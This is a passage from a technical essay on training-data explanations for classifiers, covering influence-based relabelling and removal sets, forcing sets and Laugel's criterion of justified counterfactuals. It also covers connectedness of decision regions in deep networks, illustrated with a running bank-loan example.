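change in probability ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ over S of [∇L((x, y′), θ̂) − ∇L((x, y), θ̂)]

Here f(xₜ) is the predicted probability for the test example. The minus sign comes from the first-order condition, but the formula in the paper lacks it, as does the printed algorithm. Anyone who implemented the printed version would pick the labels whose change makes the model *more* sure of its original prediction. Most of the predictions did reverse when Yang, Xu and Yu retrained their models, so their experiments presumably used the right sign. (Koh and Liang's paper has the opposite slip, a minus too many in the line where they estimate the effect of altering an example.)

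For the applicant at 42 per cent, the algorithm would pick loans at 70 per cent and stop after 13, since 13 × 0.0162 is just over 0.2. But if the bank relabels those 13 loans and retrains, her log-odds are still −0.01, so the bank still refuses her and needs to relabel a fourteenth. The estimate falls short because the formula describes the model before any change, and each relabelled loan makes the next one a little less effective. By the fourteenth, the gain per loan has fallen from 0.0162 to about 0.013.

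### How often the prediction really changes

Yang, Xu and Yu ran the algorithm on logistic regressions that predicted loan defaults or classified movie reviews, student essays, hate speech or tweets. They represented the texts by either word counts or features from BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They then relabelled the sets the algorithm returned and retrained the models.

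An earlier paper, *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023), used much the same procedure with the removal formula to look for the smallest set of examples to delete. It also introduced a slower version that updates the parameters as if the first set were gone, recalculates the influence of the examples in that set, and looks for a smaller set among them. The table compares the results of this slower version with those for relabelling, on the tasks the two studies share and on the loans. All figures are percentages of test examples.

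| Task | Features | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flip confirmed | Removal: set found | Removal: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Table of facts | 61 | 49 | – | – |
| Movie reviews | Word counts | 100 | 72 | 78 | 78 |
| Movie reviews | BERT | 100 | 73 | 79 | 72 |
| Essays | Word counts | 77 | 40 | 12 | 11 |
| Essays | BERT | 76 | 39 | 9 | 8 |
| Hate speech | Word counts | 99 | 87 | 67 | 60 |
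| Hate speech | BERT | 99 | 86 | 53 | 44 |
| Tweets | Word counts | 100 | 75 | 99 | 91 |
| Tweets | BERT | 100 | 68 | 90 | 68 |

The results of the relabelling paper don't support its abstract's claim that relabelling under 2 per cent of the training examples "can always flip a prediction". The algorithm found a set to relabel for between 61 and 100 per cent of the test examples, and retraining confirmed the flip for between 39 and 87 per cent. Some sets must also have been larger than 2 per cent of the data, because the average set for movie reviews was 138.5 examples out of 6,920, or 2 per cent. The body of the paper claims only that changing under 2 per cent is enough for many test examples.

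Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the smallest set. For confident predictions, both probably return sets that are much too large, because they add up changes in probability rather than in log-odds. When the predicted probability is 99 per cent, small changes in the log-odds barely affect it. The algorithm extrapolates this slow response in a straight line down to 50 per cent, so it requires the log-odds to fall by about 50, when a fall of 4.6 would be enough. It may then run out of examples and return nothing, which could partly explain why it found no set for 39 per cent of the loans.

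Relabelling reversed many more predictions than removal did for essays and hate speech, but removal reversed more for movie reviews and tweets represented by word counts. When the removal algorithm returned a set for one of these movie reviews, removing that set almost always reversed the prediction. The relabelling algorithm found a set for every review, so it also covered harder cases. But that can't explain the whole difference, because relabelling produced fewer confirmed reversals in total.

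The slower version of the removal algorithm cut the average set from 247 examples to 151 for movie reviews with word counts, and from 345 to 177 for tweets. But a smaller set leaves less room for error in the estimate, and for tweets the share of confirmed flips fell from 98 per cent with the simple version to 91 per cent with the slower one.

Yang, Xu and Yu found that relabelling had a much clearer advantage in set size. On clean training data, the average set for loans was 67 examples for relabelling and 440 for removal with the slower algorithm. For hate speech, the averages were 49 and 412. The factor 1/|p − y| predicts such a gap. In the bank's example, the formula gives 13 loans to relabel, or fifty of those at 50 per cent to remove.

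### Do the sets point to bad labels?

A short list saves a reviewer time only if it contains the bad labels. Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30 per cent of the training labels and applied relabelling and removal algorithms to the resulting errors. They conclude that relabelling finds noisy examples more efficiently because its sets are smaller. But for loans, the average relabelling set had 11.6 flipped labels and 22.9 correct ones, so only a third were wrong, hardly more than in the training data as a whole. With the slower removal algorithm, 45.6 out of 72.6 (63 per cent) were wrong. For hate speech, the shares were 87 per cent for relabelling and 83 per cent for removal. The loan result is to be expected from a score that ignores how badly the model fits each example.

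In another test, Yang, Xu and Yu looked for systematic bias. They arbitrarily tagged 40 per cent of the people in the loan data X and the rest Y, changed the labels of 90 per cent of the creditworthy people with tag X to "default", and trained a model on the result. For each test example the model misclassified, they measured the share of the set to relabel that came from these falsified records. It averaged 60 per cent for test examples with tag X and 23 per cent for those with tag Y.

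They don't compare these figures with chance, but their description of the data allows a rough comparison. About half the people in the loan data were creditworthy, so the falsified records made up about 18 per cent of the training data and about 26 per cent of the records labelled "default". A set that reverses a wrong prediction of default should consist mostly of records with that label, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about a quarter. The 23 per cent for tag Y is therefore no sign of bias, while the 60 per cent for tag X is more than twice what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the sets can expose a bias, although this one was easy to expose because it was extreme and followed a tag that was in the model's input.

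The individual cases are less convincing. In one, the model wrongly classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and relabelling a single training example, "TRUTH NO LIE", would have corrected the error. Yang, Xu and Yu describe the examples in such sets as closely resembling the test cases, but these two sentences share no words. They had falsified the training example's label themselves, but a moderator who didn't know that would have had to trust that the two sentences were connected.

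In a similar case from the removal study, the model classified a favourable film review as negative, and deleting one negative review from the training data would have reversed this. The two reviews shared little more than the words "sex" and "drugs". Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that such a superficial link may be a reason to overturn the prediction. Their argument applies even if the training label is correct but irrelevant, and they accept that a person has to judge its relevance.

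### Forcing sets

Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, had already proposed a different way to find a set to remove. They call a set of training examples a forcing set for a decision if training without it would have changed the decision. Instead of adding up influences, they fit a second model to the training data as closely as possible while requiring it to make the opposite decision about the test example. The training example whose loss rises most from the first model to the second conflicts most with the opposite decision. They remove that example, update both models and repeat until the second model fits the remaining data about as well as the first.

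They illustrated this with a linear classifier trained on 100 points in two crescent-shaped classes. The classifier got one test point wrong with 74 per cent confidence. When they retrained after every removal, they had to remove 11 training points before the test point lay on the decision boundary. When they used the influence formula to update the model instead, they had to remove 13.

Another experiment used an image classifier poisoned with a training image designed to cause one particular mistake. Across five such attacks, the forcing sets were much smaller than before the attack. A list of the most influential images would not have revealed this, because it doesn't show how many of them the decision depends on.

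### Why a set can matter when no member does

Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several different sets of relabelled examples may each reverse the same prediction, which complicates any attempt to contest it. The applicant at 42 per cent is the simplest example. The prediction changes only when the score crosses a threshold, and each of the fourteen relabelled loans moves the score part of the way. It hardly matters which fourteen are relabelled, because the bank has a hundred identical loans at 70 per cent. If the applicant shows that fourteen particular labels were decisive, the bank can reply that it could correct one of them and another set of fourteen would remain.

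Two examples can also each be enough to sustain a prediction. If the small bank with the threshold rule had two defaulted loans at 50 per cent instead of one, relabelling either would only produce the earlier tie between thresholds of 40 and 55, and the bank would still refuse the applicant. Relabelling both would move the threshold to 55, and she would get her loan. Neither loan has any influence alone, so adding up their individual influences gives zero for the pair, and an algorithm that ranks examples one at a time would miss both.

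Removing one example can also cancel the effect of removing another, so a forcing set may stop being one when more examples are added to it. Han and Ghosh take it as obvious that this cannot happen, but the original six loans are a counterexample. As before, removing the defaulted loan at 50 per cent gets the applicant her loan. But if the bank also removes the repaid loan at 30, the threshold returns to 40, halfway between 20 and 60, and the bank refuses her.

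In some models, labels neither back each other up nor cancel, and the smallest set is then easy to find. Linear regression is one. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs, so the influence formula for relabelling is exact for one label or for a thousand. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found another case among extremely wide neural networks. In theory, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a simpler model that compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. If the penalty on complexity is strong enough, every training example has the same weight in this model whatever the labels are. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of

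Σ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, xₜ)

where Q is the similarity between a training input and the test input. Changing a label reverses one term and leaves the others alone. Going down the list from the largest term that supports the prediction, and stopping as soon as the sign changes, therefore gives the true minimum.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues studied how many false labels a model can withstand, which is the same problem from the defender's side. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their model classified some test images correctly no matter which labels were changed, up to a limit of 1,000, or 2 per cent of the training data. This guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinite width, and the strong penalty partly explains why the model's predictions are hard to change.

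### Estimating first and retraining afterwards

For ordinary neural networks, a rough estimate can still help choose which labels to change. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, ask whether the prediction for a person depends on biased labels. They rank the training examples by two scores. One is the weight each label would have if the model were a linear regression. The other is the share of the network's internal units that respond the same way to the training example and to the person. They relabel the examples at the top of the combined ranking, retrain the network and check whether the prediction has changed.

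Kim and colleagues could also check every permitted change of a single label by retraining on three small datasets. Of the 313 test cases, 65 had at least one label whose change alone reversed the prediction. A single label can therefore be responsible for a prediction much more often than one might expect from the bank's 600 loans, although the smallest dataset had only eight or nine labels that could be changed. Kim and colleagues found a decisive label in 61 of the 65 cases by trying no more than about a tenth of the permitted labels in each. Picking labels at random succeeded in 31 cases, and picking the training examples closest to the test case succeeded in 28.

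On four larger datasets, the researchers could change up to 0.1 per cent of the labels. They reversed 113 of 800 predictions, compared with 39 for each of the simpler methods. Nobody knows how many other predictions they could have reversed within that limit, since checking every combination would take far too long. Because they retrain the network each time, a poor ranking can make them overlook a decisive set but not report a false one, provided that retraining on the original labels reproduces the original prediction.

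## When does a training example justify a prediction?

Whether a training example justifies a prediction depends on where the trained model's boundaries are and which training examples lie inside them. All of the methods so far instead search for training examples whose labels affect a prediction, even if those labels are wrong or the model predicts different ones.

Laugel and colleagues define justification by means of a path. Let f be the classifier, e the input in question and a a training example. Then a justifies e if

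- f(a) = f(e), so the model puts both in the same class;
- f(a) is also the recorded label of a; and
- there is a continuous function h from the interval [0, 1] to the space of inputs, with h(0) = a, h(1) = e, and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t.

The function h traces a path from a to e, and t is the fraction of the path completed. The path can bend, but the prediction must be the same at every point on it.

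### A pocket with no borrowers in it

The bank's threshold rule has one region for each class, so any two inputs in the same class have a path between them. The third condition matters when a class has several regions. Suppose another branch of the bank has nine past loans. The borrowers at 10, 15, 20, 50 and 80 per cent repaid, and those at 40, 45, 85 and 90 per cent defaulted. The branch uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the more common outcome among the three past loans closest to the applicant. This produces four regions:

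| Debt share | Prediction | Loans the model gets right | Loans the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Repay | 10, 15, 20 | – |
| 30–60% | Default | 40, 45 | 50 |
| 60–70% | Repay | – | – |
| Above 70% | Default | 85, 90 | 80 |

The branch refuses an applicant with a debt share of 75 per cent. The nearest inputs with the other prediction are just under 70, so a counterfactual explanation might give 69 as her target. The model predicts repayment at 69, as it correctly does for the borrowers at 10, 15 and 20 per cent, but any path from 69 to those borrowers passes through the region between 30 and 60, where the model predicts default. The borrowers at 50 and 80 per cent also repaid, and their votes create the pocket of predicted repayment between 60 and 70, but they can't justify the prediction at 69 because the model misclassifies both of them. The counterfactual at 69 is therefore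 unjustified, and the nearest justified one is just under 30.

### Why a connection should matter

Thibault Laugel's doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (2020), gives the fullest argument for the definition. The training data stand for knowledge that the user already trusts. If a path connects a counterfactual to a past case that the model got right, she can extend her trust in the model's behaviour from that case to the counterfactual. She can't do this for a counterfactual in a pocket, because no path connects it to such a case.

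A pocket can lie far from all the data, but it can also lie among many training examples of another class, where a check for outliers might not flag an unjustified input. A justified input can also be very unusual, because a single correctly classified example justifies every input in its region, however large the region is. Under the bank's original threshold rule, the three defaulted loans justify refusing anyone above 40 per cent, including someone whose debt payments are five times her income.

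The definition extends easily from counterfactual explanations to ordinary predictions, and Laugel and colleagues define connectedness for any input in their short companion paper. But there is less reason to require a connection for ordinary predictions, since the lack of a justifying example is no reason to think a prediction is wrong. If someone with a debt share of 65 per cent applied to the branch, the prediction that he would repay might well be right. The counterfactual at 69 per cent does more harm, because the applicant who receives it may spend months paying off debts to reach it.

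### Replacing the path with a chain

A path contains infinitely many points, and nobody can query a black-box model at all of them. Laugel and colleagues therefore replace the path with an epsilon-chain, a finite series of inputs that starts at e and ends at a. Consecutive inputs must be less than a distance ε apart, and the model must give them all the same class. Only the last input, a, has to be a training example. The others can be any inputs, including invented applicants. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes the chain as "a continuous set of datapoints", which could wrongly suggest that it runs through the training data.

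A chain can jump over any region narrower than ε. At the branch, the region of predicted default between the pocket and the low-debt borrowers is 30 points wide. No chain can cross it if ε is 1, but if ε is 31, a chain can step straight from 60.4 to 29.6, and the pocket appears justified.

To look for chains, Laugel and colleagues sample many inputs, keep those that the model puts in the class in question, and group them with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN. DBSCAN normally looks for dense regions, but with its minimum number of points set to 2, it puts two points in the same cluster whenever a chain of sampled points connects them in steps of at most a chosen distance ε. An input is justified if its cluster contains a correctly classified training example.

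### Searching around a test example

Laugel and colleagues built two tests on this idea. Local Risk Assessment checks for unjustified counterfactuals near a given test example. It has four steps, shown here for the applicant at 75 per cent.

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, and draw a ball around the test example that just reaches it. For the applicant, this is the loan at 20 per cent, because the model misclassifies the closer repaid loans at 80 and 50. The ball has a radius of 55 and covers debt shares from 20 to 130 per cent.
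2. Sample a large number of inputs evenly from the ball, and keep those that the model puts in the same class as that training example. The applicant's samples lie between 20 and 30 and between 60 and 70.
3. Run DBSCAN on these samples together with the training example. It finds two clusters here, and the one between 20 and 30 is justified because it contains the loan at 20.
4. Extend the search to the next nearest correctly classified example of that class, sampling only from the newly added layer. Repeat this until every remaining cluster has either joined up with a training example or stopped growing. For the applicant, the next example is the loan at 15. The new layer adds nothing to the cluster between 60 and 70, so this cluster is an unjustified pocket.

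The fourth step is necessary because a region may bend out of the ball and reach a training example outside it. In Laugel's experiments, most test examples needed fewer than 10 layers, although some classes had several thousand training examples.

The test produces two scores, S and R. S is 1 if the original ball contains any unjustified counterfactuals and 0 if it doesn't. R is the fraction of all the sampled counterfactuals that are unjustified. The applicant's S is 1 and her R is about 0.5, since the pocket is as wide as the justified region inside the ball.

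### How common are unjustified counterfactuals?

In their first experiments, Laugel and colleagues trained random forests of 200 trees on four datasets: a two-dimensional version of the iris data, an artificial set of two interlocking half-moons, Boston house prices, and criminal records from the news organisation ProPublica's study of recidivism. They also trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw smooth curved boundaries, on the Boston data. The share of test examples with unjustified counterfactuals nearby ranged from 29 per cent for the support vector machine to 81 per cent for the forest trained on the recidivism data.

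A follow-up paper by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, concludes that the choice of learning algorithm strongly affects this risk. Laugel's thesis, which covers most of the work in both papers, reports results for five algorithms. XGBoost is a form of boosted decision trees, and naive Bayes is a simple method that treats the features as independent. The figures are the percentages of test examples with an unjustified counterfactual nearby, except in the last row.

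| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 37 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine | 21 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Boston house prices | 63 | 62 | 25 | 29 | 44 |
| German credit | 93 | 93 | 92 | 76 | 27 |
| News popularity | 85 | 86 | 68 | 72 | 57 |
| Recidivism | 81 | 61 | 73 | 50 | 36 |
| Mean of R, in per cent | 22 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 6 |

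The percentages can be high even if a model has few pockets. Laugel points out that the 93 per cent of credit applicants at risk might all be near the same pocket. The averages of R are much lower than these percentages, and a pocket can be tiny. On the wine data, the random forest put 21 per cent of test examples at risk, but unjustified inputs made up only 1 per cent of the sampled counterfactuals.

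Some classifiers have no unjustified counterfactuals. Logistic regression divides the inputs into two regions with a straight boundary, and each region normally contains a training example that the model classifies correctly. A decision tree sorts inputs into boxes and gives each box the most common label among its training examples, so every box contains at least one example that justifies the other predictions in it. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. No other example becomes closer along the straight line from the input to that example, so the prediction stays the same and the example justifies it.

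This guarantee doesn't hold when trees vote. Each tree in a forest bases its vote on training examples, but different trees may use different examples, and the small area where their boxes overlap may contain none. The branch's pocket arises in the same way, from one borrower on each side of it. Laugel likewise suspects that combining many weak classifiers makes random forests and XGBoost more prone to pockets.

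Laugel also suggests that simple classifiers are less exposed to this risk but predict less accurately. The results support this for naive Bayes, but the support vector machine ranked the test examples at least as well as the forest on the Boston, news and recidivism data, and put fewer of them at risk on all three. It ranked them much worse only on the credit data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) provides more evidence that equally accurate models can differ in this way. In its experiments, changing only the final classifier, while keeping the model's internal representation of the data, left accuracy about the same but changed how easy it was to find counterfactuals.

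Overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training data, explains some of the risk. On the Boston data, the average R rose when Laugel let the trees of a forest grow deeper or made the support vector machine's boundary follow individual examples more closely. In a forest of three trees trained on the half-moons, limiting the depth to 10 levels connected a pocket to the main region of its class. But the one-nearest-neighbour classifier has no pockets, even though it overfits more than almost any other. Using three neighbours can create pockets, even though it reduces overfitting. Laugel found no clear trend as the number of neighbours rose further.

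### Do explanation methods end up in the pockets?

A pocket misleads someone only if an explanation method picks a counterfactual from it. Laugel and colleagues used their second test, Vulnerability Evaluation, to measure how often this happens. The test starts from a counterfactual that a method has produced and draws a ball around it that just reaches the nearest correctly classified example of the same class. It then samples, clusters and adds layers as before. If the counterfactual never connects to a training example, it is unjustified.

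Laugel and colleagues tried three methods. Growing Spheres samples inputs at increasing distances from the test example until it finds one in another class. HCLS looks for the input that the model most confidently puts in the other class, within a maximum distance. LORE fits a small decision tree to inputs sampled near the test example and uses the tree to identify the changes needed to reach the other class. LORE normally returns rules, so they adapted it to return a single input.

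Between 63 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals were justified, depending on the dataset and classifier. LORE did best, with 70 per cent on the iris data and between 83 and 100 per cent elsewhere. These figures cover only difficult cases, because the researchers selected test examples with an R of at least 0.25. In these cases, a counterfactual picked at random from those sampled would have been justified at most 75 per cent of the time. Most of the results were above 75 per cent, but all three methods were below it on the iris data, as was Growing Spheres on the half-moons.

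The thesis, which adds the credit and news data, reports some much lower figures. On the news data, only 30 per cent of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres and 46 per cent of those from HCLS were justified. On the recidivism data, the figure for Growing Spheres was 94 per cent in the first paper and 70 per cent in the thesis, so a single result of this kind is weak evidence.

Averaged over the five datasets in the thesis, 62 per cent of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified, at a mean distance of 0.90 from the test example. For HCLS, the figures were 74 per cent and 1.38, and for LORE 92 per cent and 1.46. Laugel and colleagues conclude that methods can reduce the risk of unjustified counterfactuals by searching further from the test example. This would make the change much harder for the branch's applicant, who would have to cut her debt share by 6 points to reach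 the unjustified counterfactual and by more than 45 to reach the nearest justified one. But distance does not explain all of the difference between methods, because on the half-moons HCLS found slightly closer counterfactuals than Growing Spheres did, and more of them were justified.

HCLS often failed to avoid pockets, even though it looks for confident predictions. Laugel infers from this that a model can be highly confident inside a pocket. A user therefore can't use the model's confidence to judge whether any past case supports an explanation.

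### Closeness to past cases

A simpler requirement is that a counterfactual should be close to a training example of its class. Laugel and colleagues measure this by the ratio

P(e) = d(e, a₀) / d(a₀, a₁)

where d is distance, a₀ is the correctly classified training example of that class nearest to e, and a₁ is the one nearest to a₀. A value near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as close to the data as the data are to each other. The ratio is a special case of the Local Outlier Factor, an established measure for detecting outliers. For the branch's counterfactual at 69 per cent, the nearest such loan is at 20 and its own nearest neighbour is at 15, so P is 49/5, or 9.8. At 29 per cent it is only 1.8.

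On the two-dimensional iris data, HCLS produced counterfactuals with a P below 3 for 86.7 per cent of the test examples, but some of the others scored around 14. For one flower, the HCLS counterfactual had a P of 12.98, while the Growing Spheres counterfactual had a P of 0.82. The paper doesn't mention that P is undefined when a₀ has an exact duplicate in the data, because d(a₀, a₁) is then zero.

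A counterfactual can be close to a training example without being connected to it, because a thin strip of another class may separate the two. In a second illustration on the iris data, with a classifier deliberately set up to create pockets, 17.8 per cent of the counterfactuals were not connected to the data. Connection does not guarantee closeness either. Under the threshold rule, the applicant whose debt payments are five times her income is connected to the defaulted loans, but her P is 43. Logistic regression never produces an unjustified counterfactual, but it can easily produce one that resembles no past case.

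*CARE* (2021) searches for counterfactuals that are both close to training examples and connected to them. It measures closeness with the Local Outlier Factor and checks connection by clustering the correctly classified training examples. This takes less computation than sampling new inputs around every counterfactual. But the model may predict another class in the gaps between training examples, so a chain of them is weaker evidence of a continuous path.

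### Distance, epsilon and labels

The original definition doesn't depend on units, because the same continuous paths would exist if the bank measured income in cents instead of euros. The tests, however, use distances to choose the nearest training example, the size of the ball and the length of a step, so their results can change with the units. Laugel rescaled the features before measuring distance, but any scale implies a judgement about how many years in a job are equivalent to a given change in income.

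Some features have no meaningful path between their values. A path from one occupation to another, or from "married" to "single", would pass through inputs that describe no one. Laugel therefore restricts the definition to numerical data and removes the other features from the datasets. For a lender, this could mean ignoring much of a loan application.

The right ε depends on how densely the test samples the ball. If ε is too large, chains jump across boundaries, and if it is too small, the samples in a single region split into separate clusters. Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sampled input and its nearest neighbour. In the thesis, they count only samples of the class in question, so one stray sample can inflate ε. If only one sample landed in the branch's pocket, at 65 per cent, its nearest neighbour would be about 35 points away. With ε at 35, a chain could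 jump out of the pocket and the test would report no risk. To limit such errors, Laugel and colleagues run the test ten times for each test example and average the results. They also recommend increasing the number of samples until R stabilises.

That works in two dimensions, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The news data have 58 features, and random points in a ball with that many dimensions lie very far apart. By a rough calculation, even with ten thousand samples, the distance from a typical sample to its nearest neighbour is about the ball's radius. Since ε must be at least that large, one step of a chain can be as long as the distance from the test example to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. Steps that long can hardly trace the shape of a region, so the test's results are much less reliable for the news data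 than for the half-moons. Laugel acknowledges that the procedure needs adapting for high-dimensional data, and that DBSCAN may also work poorly there.

The definition also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) makes this explicit when it restates the criterion, describing the training records as points on the real function that the model is meant to learn. Laugel calls the assumption debatable, since people sometimes assign wrong labels, but adopts it anyway.

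A wrong label can remove a justifying example or create a false one. Suppose a borrower defaulted but a clerk recorded that she had repaid. If the model predicts default for her, it is right, but the test counts the prediction as a mistake and excludes her record. Now suppose a clerk records a repaid loan as a default, and the bank uses a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. The model reproduces the false label, so the record counts as correctly classified and justifies refusing every applicant who is closer to it than to any other loan. This classifier would have no unjustified counterfactuals even if half of the bank's records were wrong.

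## What does connection to training data show in deep networks?

In deep networks that classify photographs, a connection to training data seems to show very little. Laugel and colleagues found unjustified pockets in models of tabular data, which had dozens of features at most. A photograph has many thousands, because each pixel has three colour values. In image classifiers, experiments have so far found only one connected region per class. If that is generally true, a path connects every input to a correctly classified training example, so every prediction meets the justification criterion.

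### Building a path between two images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for such paths in CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per colour value, and the straight line between two images is a gradual cross-fade. The search takes two images that the network puts in the same class and goes through these steps:

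1. Blend the two images evenly, which gives the midpoint of the line between them.
2. If the network puts the blend in another class, change the blend as little as possible until it returns to the right one.
3. Check sample points along the two straight segments that join the blend to the original images. If they are all in the right class, the path is complete.
4. Otherwise, treat each segment as a new pair of images and start again.

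Fawzi and colleagues tried this on three kinds of pairs, 1,000 of each. The first kind paired two photographs from the validation set, which is kept out of training. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial image, a picture of something else that they had altered very slightly to make the network put it in the photograph's class. The third paired a photograph with random noise altered in the same way. The search found a path for every pair.

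Most of the paths were nearly straight. A plain cross-fade between two validation photographs stayed in the class about 80 per cent of the time. But random blends of five or more photographs from one class usually fell outside it, so the regions are connected but not convex (a convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points).

The adversarial pairs matter most for explanations. In an image classifier, a method that looks for the nearest input in another class will tend to find an adversarial image. Such an image is useless as a counterfactual explanation because a person can't see what changed.

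### When a single region is guaranteed

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that some networks can have only one region per class. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, called the activation. The theorem has three conditions:

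- The first hidden layer has no more units than the input has features, and no later hidden layer has more units than the one before it.
- The activation is continuous, always increases, and can produce any number, however large or small.
- The weights have full rank, which here means that no unit's weights are a combination of those of other units in its layer.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the network predicts a class wherever that class's score is higher than every other score. Each comparison gives a flat boundary, so the set of points assigned to the class is convex and therefore connected. Under the three conditions, tracing a connected set back through a layer always gives another connected set, so the class's region in the input space is also connected.

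This argument fails when a layer is wider than the one before it. The narrower layer's outputs fill only a thin slice of the wider layer's space, and a slice through a connected shape can be in separate pieces, as when a cut crosses both arms of a horseshoe. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on a problem with two features and found separate regions with as few as three hidden units.

The theorem also fails for ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a ReLU network that meets the other two conditions but has a class in two pieces. The theorem does cover Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers. Many image classifiers, including CaffeNet, use ReLU, and many have early layers much wider than their input. Vision transformers, a newer type, aren't simple chains of such layers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain what Fawzi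 and colleagues found.

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a weaker result that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every piece of a region extends to infinity, so no class can have an enclosed pocket. They also note that a region can still fall into separate pieces within a limited range of inputs. This matters for photographs because colour values have a minimum and a maximum, and a path that goes outside them passes through arrays of numbers that no image file can hold.

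Nguyen and colleagues regard connected regions as a weakness. They rotated one handwritten digit 1 to make two classes, "red" for angles within 5 degrees of upright and "blue" for tilts of 15 to 20 degrees to either side. They trained a network that met the conditions of the theorem until it classified every training image correctly. The true blue class has two parts with red between them, but the theorem implies that the network's blue region must connect the two parts.

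To find a connection, they altered a red image slightly so that the network called it blue. They drew straight lines from this adversarial image to a blue image on each side. The network predicted blue with high confidence along both lines, although many of the images on them look red. By Laugel and colleagues' definition, the blue training images justify the adversarial one. Nguyen and colleagues cite the same kind of path as evidence that the network is too narrow and vulnerable to attack.

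### Loops as well as paths

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether decision regions are simply connected, which is a stronger property than being connected. A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and any loop inside it can be shrunk to a point without leaving the region. A disc has this property, but a flat ring does not, because a loop around the hole cannot be shrunk to a point within the ring, even though a path joins any two of the ring's points.

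They built each loop from four images with the same predicted class, joined by paths of the kind that Fawzi and colleagues used, and then tried to fill it with a surface. A program covered the loop with a four-sided patch and checked the network's prediction at a grid of points on it. It accepted the patch if every grid point was in the class, or if all four corners were and the patch was smaller than half a grey level, where one grey level is the smallest step in brightness in an ordinary image file. Otherwise, it divided the patch into four, moved any new corners that were outside the class back into it, and tested the smaller patches in the same way. If any patches still failed after 14 rounds of division, the loop counted as unresolved.

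The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet classifiers. Four of the classifiers were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and two were transformers. The program filled between 6.5 per cent (DenseNet-121) and 41.5 per cent (Swin-T) of the loops without dividing the first patch. Since every loop contains four paths, the study also extends the earlier result about paths from one network to six more.

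To check that the program couldn't fill just any loop, Swaminathan and Akgün also tried it on an artificial region with a hole. The program left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but missed the hole and accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. They also rechecked two finished surfaces more densely and found 6 of 8,450 points in the wrong class, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small.

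The researchers compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The comparison is imperfect, because the untrained networks put almost every image in one class and the researchers had to adjust the scores to get several classes. A loop that the program fails to fill also doesn't prove that there is a hole. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the trained networks, both because they use ReLU and because their first layer turns 3,072 colour values into 65,536 outputs.

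Justification requires only a path to the training data, so the absence of holes doesn't make any more inputs justified. But it would rule out one way of repairing the criterion, which is to reject paths that go around a hole. In a simply connected region, any path can be bent gradually into any other with the same endpoints without leaving the region. A stricter criterion would have to depend on which inputs a path passes through.

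### Why the criterion may reject nothing

If each class has one connected region, and the network correctly classifies at least one training example of each class, then a path leads from that example to every other input in its region. This single example therefore justifies all of them, including ordinary photographs, adversarial images and noise. Laugel and colleagues seem to have expected part of this. At the end of their paper, they mention that ongoing experiments suggest adversarial examples satisfy their definition, and they leave high-dimensional data to future work.

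The connection may not depend on what the network learned. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem applies to any full-rank weights, including random ones. An untrained network that meets its conditions has one connected region per class, so if it classifies one training example in a class correctly by luck, that example justifies every input the network assigns to that class. Laugel and colleagues wanted to distinguish knowledge that came from the data from accidents of the fitting, but a path in such a network is not evidence of either.

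Extra features make connection easier, as the example of the bank's branch shows. With debt share as the only feature, no path connects the pocket of predicted repayment to the low-debt borrowers. Suppose the branch also records years in the current job, and a new model predicts repayment for anyone with more than 50 years, whatever their debts. A path can now go from the pocket up past 50 years, across to low debt and back down. This makes the pocket justified, even though the path passes through combinations of features that no applicant has ever had. A photograph allows such detours in thousands of directions, which may be one reason why nobody has found pockets in image classifiers.

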